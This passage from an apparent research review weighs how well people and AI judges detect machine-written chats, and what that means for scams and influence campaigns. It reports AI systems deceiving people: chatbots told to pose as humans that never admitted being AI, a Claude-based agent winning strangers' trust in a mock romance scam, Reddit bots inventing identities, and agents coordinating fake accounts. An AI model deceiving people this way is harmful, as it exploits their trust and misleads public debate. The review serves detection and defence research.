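No experiment appears to have trained people on one model's chats and then tested them on another model, or on the same model with a persona prompt. The closest substitute is Russell and colleagues' article study, in which three experts who had never used Claude still recognised at least 97% of its articles. A fourth recognised only 80% and mistook 30% of the human authors for AI, after relying heavily on a list of typical AI words that didn't fit Claude. Training based on such a list would probably go out of date as quickly as the list itself.

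### GPT-4o as a judge of chats

Language models did poorly as judges in early tests, even though they can read thousands of conversations without fatigue and have seen far more AI-written text than any person. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of imitation games to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both were right less often than chance.

In the newer experiment, Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same transcripts and instructions as the student readers. It was right 49% of the time, significantly less often than the readers or the original judges. Rathi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. Calculating d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias) from their percentages suggests another explanation.

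| Judge | Machines recognised | People recognised | All verdicts right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who asked the questions | 60% | 71% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Student readers | 53% | 73% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 92% | 49% | 0.73 | 1.04 |

GPT-4o separated machines from people about as well as the student readers did, but its accuracy was low because it called 81% of the witnesses human when nearly two-thirds of them were machines. With the same ability to tell the two apart (d′) but the readers' threshold for calling a witness human, it would have been right about 61% of the time. GPT-4o was also right more often when it was more confident, which suggests it had useful information that its yes-or-no verdicts left out.

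The AI judge gave reasons similar to people's but emphasised style even more. It was more likely than the students to cite politeness and perfect grammar as signs of a machine, and an informal tone or humour as signs of a person. As a result, it judged GPT-4o to be human 95% of the time when GPT-4o used the informal persona.

Other models lean the same way. In the group chats of Di Maio and colleagues, AI participants consistently took too many others for human.

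### Seven chatbots that asked their own questions

An AI judge can also conduct the interview. A study from Paris Cité University, published in Computers in Human Behavior Reports, tested seven chatbots in this role, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each asked a person or another model up to ten questions, then gave a verdict, a probability and reasons (Müller 2026, *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*). The chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests, according to *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal 2026).

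Müller gives a total of 238 tests. Presumably 140 of them were with people, since 20 members of the research group took part and each could have faced all seven judges. The judges caught 6.1% of the AI participants that had only a short instruction to hide what they were and seem human. They caught none of the others, which had detailed instructions to keep a consistent personality, vary their short answers and make small mistakes.

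A strong leaning towards "human" explains much of this but not all, because the judges gave AI participants a higher average probability of being human (88%) than real people (78%). Their method may have contributed, since they asked mostly about feelings, memories and behaviour, and based their verdicts mainly on whether the personality seemed authentic and the emotions believable. Such answers are as hard for an AI judge to check as for a person. The judges rarely identified an AI, and when they did, it was mainly because its answers were conspicuously structured and uniform.

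The human side of the comparison is weak because 20 colleagues from one research group may write more formally or more alike than people in general.

### Inverse Turing Bench

Newer models have done much better on the three-party games of 2026. Hager and colleagues turned 557 of those games into a public benchmark. For each game, the judge reads both conversations and picks the one with the human witness, so a tendency to answer "human" cannot affect the result. They compared language models with the people who originally judged the games and with GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of AI text.

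| Judge | All games | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | – | – |

The middle column includes ELIZA, which Claude and GPT-5.5 recognised every time. GPTZero recognised it in only 59% of cases, because a program from the 1960s doesn't write like a language model. Hager and colleagues call GPTZero more of an LLM detector than an AI detector. The persona prompt lowered the accuracy of Claude and GPT-5.5 by more than 35 percentage points but made no noticeable difference to GPTZero.

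The persona therefore misled both people and AI judges, but it left evidence in the text. Hager and colleagues confirmed this by training a small language model, DistilBERT, on labelled conversations. It was right 78% of the time on games it had not seen. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance, so the machines differed from people in how they put words together rather than in which words they used.

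These results may make the newer AI judges look better than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out after the models they had to identify, so their training data may include text by those models. The human judges also had only five minutes to hold two conversations, while the AI judges received both complete transcripts.

### Trained classifiers across six tasks

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that AI judges beat people, but most of their AI judges were simple classifiers, trained to separate human responses from machine ones using a list of numbers representing each response's content. People were right about 53% to 58% of the time in each of the six tasks, three of which involved images, such as naming the objects in a picture. The table shows two of the language tasks.

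| Task and judge | Machines recognised | People recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, people | 46% | 67% | 0.3 |
| Image captions, classifier | 83% | 72% | 1.5 |
| Conversations, people | 47% | 66% | 0.3 |
| Conversations, classifier | 67% | 65% | 0.8 |

The classifier's result for conversations is impressive because it was given one sentence at a time, while people read the whole exchange. It also used different evidence than people did. Blenderbot was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to detect but the hardest for people.

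But much of the advantage came from training. When the classifiers learned from only as many examples as people had seen with feedback, people did better on captions and about equally well on conversations. The classifiers did slightly worse than people on conversations by a model they had not trained on. ChatGPT, which had no special training, judged conversations poorly until the researchers showed it one labelled example.

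### Why the results differ

Instructions to seem human account for the largest differences. In the study by Russell and colleagues, adding the guidebook to o1-pro's prompt cut the share of its articles that GPT-4o recognised as AI-written from 57% to 7%. When GPT-4o was given the same guidebook to use as a judge, it recognised only 3%. The persona prompt had a similar effect on Claude and GPT-5.5 in the three-party games.

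Human judges also do better when a model is bad at passing as a person. In a small live test by Zhang and colleagues, people told GPT-3.5-Turbo from a person every time, sometimes because it refused a question and explained that it was an AI. When the researchers switched to a Llama model without such safeguards, 28 judges no longer got every answer right.

Whether conversations are judged singly or in pairs matters nearly as much for AI judges, because so many of them lean towards "human". Claude Opus 4.6 caught at most 16% of the machine messages when it judged them one at a time in Laubrock's pilot study, but it was right in 78% of the paired games. The materials differ, so pairing can't explain the whole gap. The comparison is cleaner for GPTZero, which classified 77% of individual conversations and 89% of pairs correctly. If it had no bias towards either answer, 77% corresponds to a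 d′ of about 1.5, which predicts 86% for pairs, so the format would account for most of the improvement.

Length has a less regular effect. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the commercial detector Pangram remained accurate on most passages of under 50 words, while other detectors became less reliable. In chats, a longer conversation gives a persona more chances both to slip and to convince the judge. GPT-4o was less accurate on longer transcripts, and Hager and colleagues found no steady improvement with length for any judge.

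The judge model's generation clearly matters when the conversations stay the same: GPT-3.5 scored 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78%. Newer models don't always do better, though, and more reasoning can reduce accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 63% of games without extended reasoning and 58% with the maximum amount. A judge can also recognise models of its own generation. GPT-5 did so about nine times in ten in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where nobody had told the models to write like people. The seven chatbots in the Paris study almost always failed to recognise models of their own generation, all of which had instructions to seem human.

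## What the findings mean for fraud

Unlike a judge in an imitation game, someone who gets a message from a fraudster has to decide whether to click a link, share a password or send money, and may never wonder whether a chatbot is writing to them.

| | Contest judge | Fraud victim |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Knows that a machine may be present | Usually gets none |
| Reason to talk | To find the machine | A plausible pretext, such as a wrong number or a problem at the bank |
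| Topic | Judge can ask anything | Fraudster steers the conversation |
| Time | Often five minutes | Minutes to months |
| Pressure | Little | Fear, affection or a deadline |
| Partner claims to be | Some human | Often a particular person or organisation |
| Decision | Human or machine | Whether to do what the partner asks |

The lack of a warning is probably the biggest handicap, because people rarely look for a machine, or for a lie, until something makes them suspicious. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints about internet crime, describes an operation in which agents contact people who are losing money to fake cryptocurrency investments. Of the 3,780 victims they notified in 2025, 78% didn't know they were being defrauded.

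Fraudsters can also choose whom they talk to, while a contest has to accept sceptical judges. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Most were survivors of human trafficking. The operations run romance-baiting scams, in which a stranger builds a friendship or romance over weeks of messages and then recommends a fake investment. Workers start with a "wrong number" text or a dating profile, ask about the person's job and daily life, and drop anyone who keeps expressing doubts. The scam can then continue with only the people who ask few awkward questions.

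Some of the differences favour the victim. Someone who has weeks rather than minutes can check facts or ask a friend for advice. A claim to be a particular person or company is also easier to check than a claim to be human. The fraudster also has to ask for something eventually, and the victim can assess that request without knowing who or what is making it. But suspicion alone may not protect people. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people often went along with scam calls even after saying they were suspicious.

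### Machines posing as strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the trust-building part of a romance scam. For a week, 22 participants, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. The participants believed that the study was about how relationships form online and that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation. Its software split replies into short bursts, added small typos, waited before answering and restarted the chat after long silences. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic.

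Participants trusted the AI significantly more than the human partner and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner recommended a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) to install its app, and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four).

The experiment shows that a machine can win a stranger's trust over a week, but it is weaker evidence that machines do this better than professional scammers. The human partners had only six hours of training and took part as part of their regular work. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some participants may just have preferred the app the AI recommended.

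A few participants briefly suspected the AI, usually because it knew so much. One asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, and believed the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects. Yet when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once one knows the outcome. That could explain why the signs seemed clear afterward, but not why so many people picked the right partner, since guessing would do this well less than once in 10,000 tries. The conversations must have contained usable evidence that participants had overlooked or explained away. However, participants could compare the AI with a real person, which a fraud victim usually can't do.

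Asking chatbots directly whether they were AI didn't expose them. Gressel and colleagues put five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", to three commercial models instructed to pose as a person. They asked each model each question 20 times, and none of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI.

Email fraud may not involve a conversation. *Spear phishing* means sending a deceptive message tailored to one recipient, typically to get them to click a link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment with 101 participants in four groups.

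| Emails | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

If the groups were about equal in size, each had only about 25 people, and the true rate for the automated emails could be from about 35% to 72%. The experiment therefore can't show that AI is exactly as good as an expert, but the gap between the automated and generic emails is too large to be due to chance. The AI tool personalised each message with information it had collected about the recipient, which probably explains much of the gap. The main advantage for criminals may be cost, as the paper estimates that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

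Recognising AI writing would be of limited use against such emails. Honest companies also send automated messages, so a recipient who can tell that a machine wrote an email still has to work out whether it is fraudulent.

### Imitating someone the victim knows

In a romance scam, a chatbot only has to pass as human, because the victim has never met the person it claims to be. A chatbot posing as the victim's brother or boss also has to fit what the victim knows about that person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) studied the imitation of specific people in *Who are you?*, using what they call the Personal Imitation Game.

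An interrogator spends up to ten minutes in a chat room with two anonymous players. One is the target, who knows the interrogator and chats naturally. The other is an impersonator who tries to sound like the target. They discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator then says which player is the target. Players can be disqualified for asking unrelated personal questions, such as what someone gave them for their birthday, because these would make the game too easy.

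Ten groups of three people who knew one another first played without any AI. Wellyanto and colleagues then built an AI imitation of their lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. They gave it his results on a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the system searched about 434,000 messages from his past conversations and added the most relevant passages to the prompt.

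Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for more than six years on average, played against this system. They knew that one player in each game was an impostor, but not that AI was involved. In some games, the AI competed with the author himself. In others, it competed with a friend who was also imitating him, while the interrogator believed that one of the two was really the author.

| The interrogator chose between | Games | Result | 95% interval |
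|---|---|---|---|
| The real person and a human impersonator | 30 | Real person chosen in 57% | 39% to 73% |
| The AI and a friend, both imitating the author | 10 | AI chosen in 70% | 40% to 89% |
| The author and the AI | 20 | Author chosen in 65% | 43% to 82% |

None of these results differs significantly from chance, but the study could easily have missed a real ability to recognise the author. Even if friends could do so 65% of the time, a study with 20 games would produce a significant result only about one time in four. The author also had to answer two chats at once in these games, which may have made him harder to recognise.

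The games without AI suggest that ten minutes of text on a neutral subject may reveal little about identity, whoever the impostor is. Knowing someone well did not reliably help. In the group with the closest relationships, interrogators were wrong in all three games, while in the next two closest groups they were right in every game. Close friends know what to look for in each other's writing, but an impostor who is a close friend can use the same knowledge to imitate it.

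In interviews after the all-human games, most groups mentioned word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of how diligent or outgoing someone was. They rarely mentioned reply speed. Five of the seven friends who mistook the AI for the author when acting as interrogators also cited style.

Other friends noticed that the AI overdid the author's style. It used too many emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" in the same format, and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a chat when the author usually saves it for the end. It also failed to push back when someone called it incompetent, which one friend found out of character. In at least one game, a friend recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had both attended a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't take up the subject.

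When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. The question may have prompted some of these answers.

These results are hard to apply directly to fraud because the game banned the kind of personal question that someone who gets a strange message from a friend can ask. But the interrogators knew that somebody was lying, while the recipient of a single message from a "friend" usually has no such warning. The AI also had the author's full cooperation, including an autobiography written for the purpose, which a thief who stole a phone would not have, even if he might get the messages.

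How well the recipient knows the person being imitated probably matters too. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a study in which AI imitations of one volunteer failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. An employee who has only exchanged a few emails with the company's head may be closer to a stranger.

### Recognising cloned voices

Phone fraudsters can copy a person's voice as well as their writing style. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people and ran two tests with separate groups of listeners.

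In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were clones. When a pair contained a real voice and its clone, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two people with similar voices.

In the other test, 300 listeners heard one recording at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. This gives a d′ of about 0.7, close to that of the students who read chat transcripts. So listeners who are thinking about AI do somewhat better than chance, but a clone can still sound convincingly like a particular person.

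Most of the recordings lasted only a few seconds. Listeners did better with longer recordings and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. This advice is plausible but untested, since the listeners in the experiment could not ask the voice questions. The cues listeners mentioned were of mixed value. Many cited background noise, for example, but it had no significant effect on accuracy.

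Later experiments have produced mixed results. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners called 58% of clones and 62% of real voices human. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′ = 0.10) did not differ significantly from zero. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings and chosen human recordings without hesitations, so listeners had fewer cues than they would on a real call. By contrast, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people classified voices significantly better than chance.

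These experiments used the voices of strangers. Parents know their children's voices far better, and might notice a flaw that a stranger would miss. But they might be too frightened to listen carefully if the voice says there has been an accident.

Bhatti and colleagues came closer to the content of a real scam by having two men and two AI voices read the openings of fraudulent calls, such as a fake warning from a bank. The 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time, but the researchers counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so this score does not necessarily mean that listeners did worse than guessing. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell the human voices from the AI ones, was about zero. Listeners took pauses and words like "um" as signs of a person, although the researchers had scripted the same ones for both kinds of voice.

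All 16 recordings were scam calls, and people read eight of them aloud. A listener who correctly labelled those eight as human would still not have known that they were scams.

### What the loss figures can show

The FBI received about a million internet crime complaints in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. It classed 22,364 of these complaints as AI-related.

| Type of crime | Reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
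|---|---|---|---|
| All | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

In business email compromise, criminals impersonate a business contact by email or take over the contact's account, often to redirect a payment. The last row includes "distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to distress scams.

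The figures cannot isolate AI's role in fraud. A complaint counts as AI-related only if it contains information about AI, so the victim must usually have noticed or suspected that AI was used. The FBI acknowledges that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. Someone who never suspects they were talking to a chatbot will probably report an ordinary romance scam.

The count of AI-related frauds could also be too high, because a victim might blame AI for something a person did, or mention it only because the fraudster was advertising an AI investment scheme. Even when a criminal did use AI, the same scam might have worked without it. The FBI's comparison for older victims can't show whether AI's share is growing, because it has no AI-related figures for 2023 or 2024.

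### Defences that rely on the victim's ear

The common advice to look for bad grammar or a stilted tone is less useful now that scammers no longer have to write in a language they barely know. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers routinely use it to correct the tone of rough drafts, translate messages, or suggest a reply to the victim's latest text.

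The advice also conflicts with common ideas about how to spot AI. Someone who thinks errors reveal a scammer and perfect writing reveals a chatbot has reason to distrust every message. The trials found that typos and casual wording can indicate either a person or a chatbot, depending on the model's instructions.

Brief training may not solve the problem either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that practice changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make the listeners more accurate. In Bhatti and colleagues' scam-call experiment, the nine people who had taken part in a cybersecurity awareness programme averaged 6.4 correct answers out of 16, compared with 6.0 for the whole group. The results for professional editors suggest that longer training might do more.

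But people who could always spot a chatbot would still be vulnerable to human scammers, who pass any test of humanity and could also pass a check that an account belongs to a real person. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, people still did most of the chatting, often with words from ChatGPT, and senior staff took over when it was time to get the money. When a person pastes in a machine's replies, the conversation is not simply human or machine.

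### Defences outside the conversation

Other defences, such as call-backs and code words, check the claim or the request instead of the voice or writing style, so they can stop human fraudsters as well as machines. There seem to be no controlled trials of either, and the case for them rests mostly on reasoning and individual incidents.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations can no longer trust a familiar voice or face without an additional check. The simplest check is to end the conversation and call the person or organisation on a number one already has. According to the FBI, a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 in August 2025 after receiving an email that impersonated their lawyers. Calling the lawyers first would probably have exposed the fraud.

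A call-back fails if the fraudster supplied the number, or if a criminal has taken over the real one. The FBI received 971 complaints in 2025 about SIM swapping, a way of hijacking a phone number. A call-back also does little against a romance scam, because the person on the other end is invented and there is nobody else to call.

Families and colleagues can agree on a code word in advance. A cloned voice doesn't help an impostor who doesn't know the word. But people have to remember to ask for it when they are frightened, and they have to keep it out of their messages, because an impersonator with access to a message archive, like the one in the Personal Imitation Game, could find it there.

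Payment delays give victims time to reconsider and banks time to act. In 2025, the FBI and banks tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved. This is indirect evidence for delays, since it shows that money can often be recovered if someone acts while it is still in the banking system. But these were cases in which a freeze seemed worth trying, so the 58% success rate doesn't show how much a general delay would save. Delays would also help less when a victim has trusted a scammer for weeks and is happy to wait another day. Much of the money in investment scams moves as cryptocurrency, which banks can't simply recall.

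The most general defence is to check the request itself, preferably with someone outside the conversation. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The banks detected the fraud without having to work out who or what had written the payment instructions. The receiving bank recognised the account from an earlier fraud and alerted the city's bank, which found that the instructions were false and recalled the money.

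The FBI estimates that its warnings to victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud saved them $226 million in 2025. That estimate depends on how much more the victims would have sent, which nobody can know. But 78% of them had been unaware of the fraud and needed someone else to recognise it.

Victims can also check a request in a way that doesn't reveal the scam. Someone might test an investment platform by withdrawing a small sum, but scammers often allow this early on to gain the victim's trust.

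## What the findings mean for influence operations

OpenAI uses the term "influence operation" in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) for deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics without revealing who is behind them. A fraudster has to interact with each victim, but most people who encounter an influence operation only read a comment that one stranger wrote to another, without replying.

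These readers are displaced judges, and they have less evidence than the students who read transcripts of imitation games. Those transcripts contained questions meant to expose a machine, and hardly anyone asks such questions in an ordinary thread about schools or tariffs. A reader may also see only one comment from each account.

### The Collective Turing Test

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) studied how well readers recognise whole discussions written by AI. They took real Reddit threads from December 2023 and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B replace every comment, one at a time. Each replacement was about as long as the original, answered the same comment and appeared under the same invented username. Participants saw the two versions side by side and tried to pick the human one.

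The 203 participants who passed the attention checks made 1,205 choices and were right 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o (d′ of about 0.6) and 56% against Llama (d′ of about 0.2). Bouleimen and colleagues point out that the 39% error rate exceeds the 30% in Turing's forecast, but it is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants saw the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments of a discussion. Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge. Accuracy was significantly higher with eight comments than with one, but fell back towards chance with 16, perhaps because participants got tired. Since only one length stood out, the peak at eight could be a coincidence.

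Participants described afterwards what had helped them, and Bouleimen and colleagues analysed the answers of the 58 who had been right at least 80% of the time.

| Sign of AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Formal, polished or robotic writing | 49% |
| Few typos and little slang | 21% |
| Too much agreement, too little personality | 19% |
| Too much explanation | 16% |
| Excessive politeness | 14% |
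| Long comments | 14% |

(The paper's text attributes the 49% to "tone" rather than formality.) These 58 people may not have been especially good judges. Most participants made six choices, so a score of 80% meant getting at least five right. If all 203 had been equally skilled and right 61% of the time, about 51 would have scored that high by luck. Some of the 58 also mentioned long comments, although the researchers had matched the lengths.

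The complaint about too much agreement is more interesting because it is about how the supposed users behaved towards one another, which a reader can't see in a single comment.

The task was easier than it would be on a real forum because participants knew that one discussion was artificial and had a human version to compare it with. The models also had no personas, only instructions to behave like Reddit users. A campaign that gave each account its own character might be harder to spot.

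### Undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People go there to explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta".

The researchers, who remained anonymous, described their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, a language model wrote 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. In one condition, the model also received a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The software waited at least ten minutes before posting, and usually about 15, so that a fast reply wouldn't reveal that it was automated.

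Many of the comments included an invented personal history. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of them. In 43%, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group, and 65% appealed to personal experience. A believable backstory seemed to be one of the better signs of a person in the chat trials, but in these comments it was part of the deception.

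The comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so almost nobody reading a single thread could compare two of them. Across the whole collection, Jaidka and Ahmed found more appeals to authority than earlier studies had found in human comments on the forum. They also found disagreement in 93% of the comments, but this is weaker evidence that a machine wrote them, because the forum requires direct replies to challenge the poster's view.

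### Whether anyone noticed

According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, but that doesn't prove that nobody suspected it. Users may normally have hesitated to call someone a bot in public. When the forum's moderators announced the experiment in April 2025, they had to explain that one of their rules did not prohibit discussing the fake accounts under that announcement (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*).

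Reddit itself did better. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that 21 of the researchers' 34 initial accounts were "shadow-banned" within two weeks, so other users could no longer see their posts. A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit also said it had not known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, because a platform can recognise a fake account without knowing who runs it.

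The remaining 13 accounts posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that received about 7,000. If people wrote all the other comments, a reader as skilled as the students in the imitation games would have been wrong more than 99% of the time when accusing a commenter of being a chatbot.

### What the comments achieved

The draft reports how often comments earned a delta.

| Comments | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
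|---|---|---|
| AI, with a profile of the poster | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, with the post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human replies to the poster | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The gap is large, but the comparison favours the AI. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes hasty replies. The software also skipped posts that required recent knowledge, and the researchers dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because the posts had since been deleted. Profiling the poster made no clear difference. The experiment also does not show that secrecy made the comments more persuasive, because no group saw the same arguments labelled as AI.

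People on r/changemyview have asked to hear the other side, unlike most people scrolling through social media. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how much that could matter. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation openly about the subject moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

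Participants had few chances to see the hidden arguments. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned. If the arguments had no effect on those people, the average effect on the rest was still only about 0.06.

These participants knew they were using a chatbot but not its aim. An influence operation usually hides both. It can also post where people are already discussing its subject, and use many accounts to make an opinion look popular, which Velez and colleagues did not test. Their result still makes it risky to predict a campaign's effect from experiments in which people set out to debate a chatbot. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, likewise considers it an open question whether foreign campaigns that use AI change public opinion, although AI can help them produce more and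 better material.

### Objections to the experiment

The researchers argued that they could not ask for consent because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. They said they had checked every comment for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university's ethics commission called the risks minimal but gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

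The moderators objected that people had come to talk to other people, not to be experimented on. AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also said that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without returning to the ethics commission. In one prompt, published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

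The experiment may also have harmed the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots. The researchers who ran the experiment later apologised and decided not to publish.

### How investigators found recent operations

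Most of what the public knows about how real influence campaigns use AI comes from companies that can see how their customers use their models. OpenAI's reports describe the following cases, among others.

| Reported | Apparent origin | Activity | Evidence in ChatGPT accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Chinese law enforcement | Campaigns against critics at home and abroad | Request to plan a smear campaign; status reports to edit |
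| June 2026 | China | Posts blaming AI data centres for electricity prices | Comments, images and work reports |
| October 2026 | Russia | Fake research centre in Latin America | Internal reports to a superior |
| October 2026 | Iran | Articles by invented journalists | Articles, comments and internal reports |

In the February case, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the same user asked it to edit status reports, which described a much wider effort. In June, OpenAI could connect an image edited with ChatGPT to a post on X by an account that was probably fake. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the operators asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. (OpenAI has an interest in this case,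 since it needs data centres.)

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian operation used seven invented Western journalists to place nearly 100 articles. An editor who received one of these articles could have tried to phone the author or look up their earlier work, but a reader of the published article would have little reason to do either.

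The Russian operation, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", relied much less on machine-written text. It ran a "Social Research Center" through an invented woman named Mia Clark and hired people in Latin America to do research. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they apparently didn't know they were working for Russians and wrote much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI still put the operation in Category 5, higher than any it had previously disrupted, on a scale that measures how far an operation spreads rather than how many people it persuades.

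In all four cases, the operators gave themselves away by describing their work to a company that could read it, which is evidence that readers of their posts didn't have. The cases are also a biased sample, because an AI company can't see operators who run openly available models on their own computers. Some operators already use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

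### Evidence across accounts

Platforms and outside investigators can also look for signs that accounts are connected. Fake accounts may post the same link within seconds of each other, repeat the same sentences, or go quiet during the same holidays. The platform can see whether they share an internet address, a device or a recovery phone number.

Any one of these coincidences may be innocent, but several together can be convincing. Suppose that one pair of accounts in 10,000 has the same operator, and that each coincidence is ten times as common among such pairs as among others. If the coincidences are independent, the probability of a shared operator is only 0.1% after one, 50% after four and 99% after six. They often aren't independent, because members of a real political movement share the same links and slogans at the same time. An investigator who relied on those alone would accuse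 many genuine supporters.

OpenAI dealt with this problem when it compared several groups of accounts on X. Accounts from two of the groups had quoted the same post by an unrelated user, and another account had shared images that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had also posted. OpenAI treated that overlap as a sign of a possible connection, but not proof.

Capable AI agents could weaken much of this evidence. A model can express one message in a thousand different ways, which defeats a search for repeated text. It can also give each account its own interests, vocabulary and active hours. The Zurich software already varied its delays. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its model Claude to decide when about 100 fake accounts should comment, like or share, and what they should write.

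Other traces are harder to remove. The accounts still need internet connections, phone numbers and someone to pay for them, and they have to support the same cause often enough to be useful. An operator can make them coordinate less, but then they do less to make an opinion look popular. Yan and colleagues warn that coordinated agents could manipulate discussion at scale because people can't recognise them individually. Their experiment supports the claim that people can't recognise individual agents, but they didn't test whether a platform would detect the coordination.

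### Disclosure laws and labels

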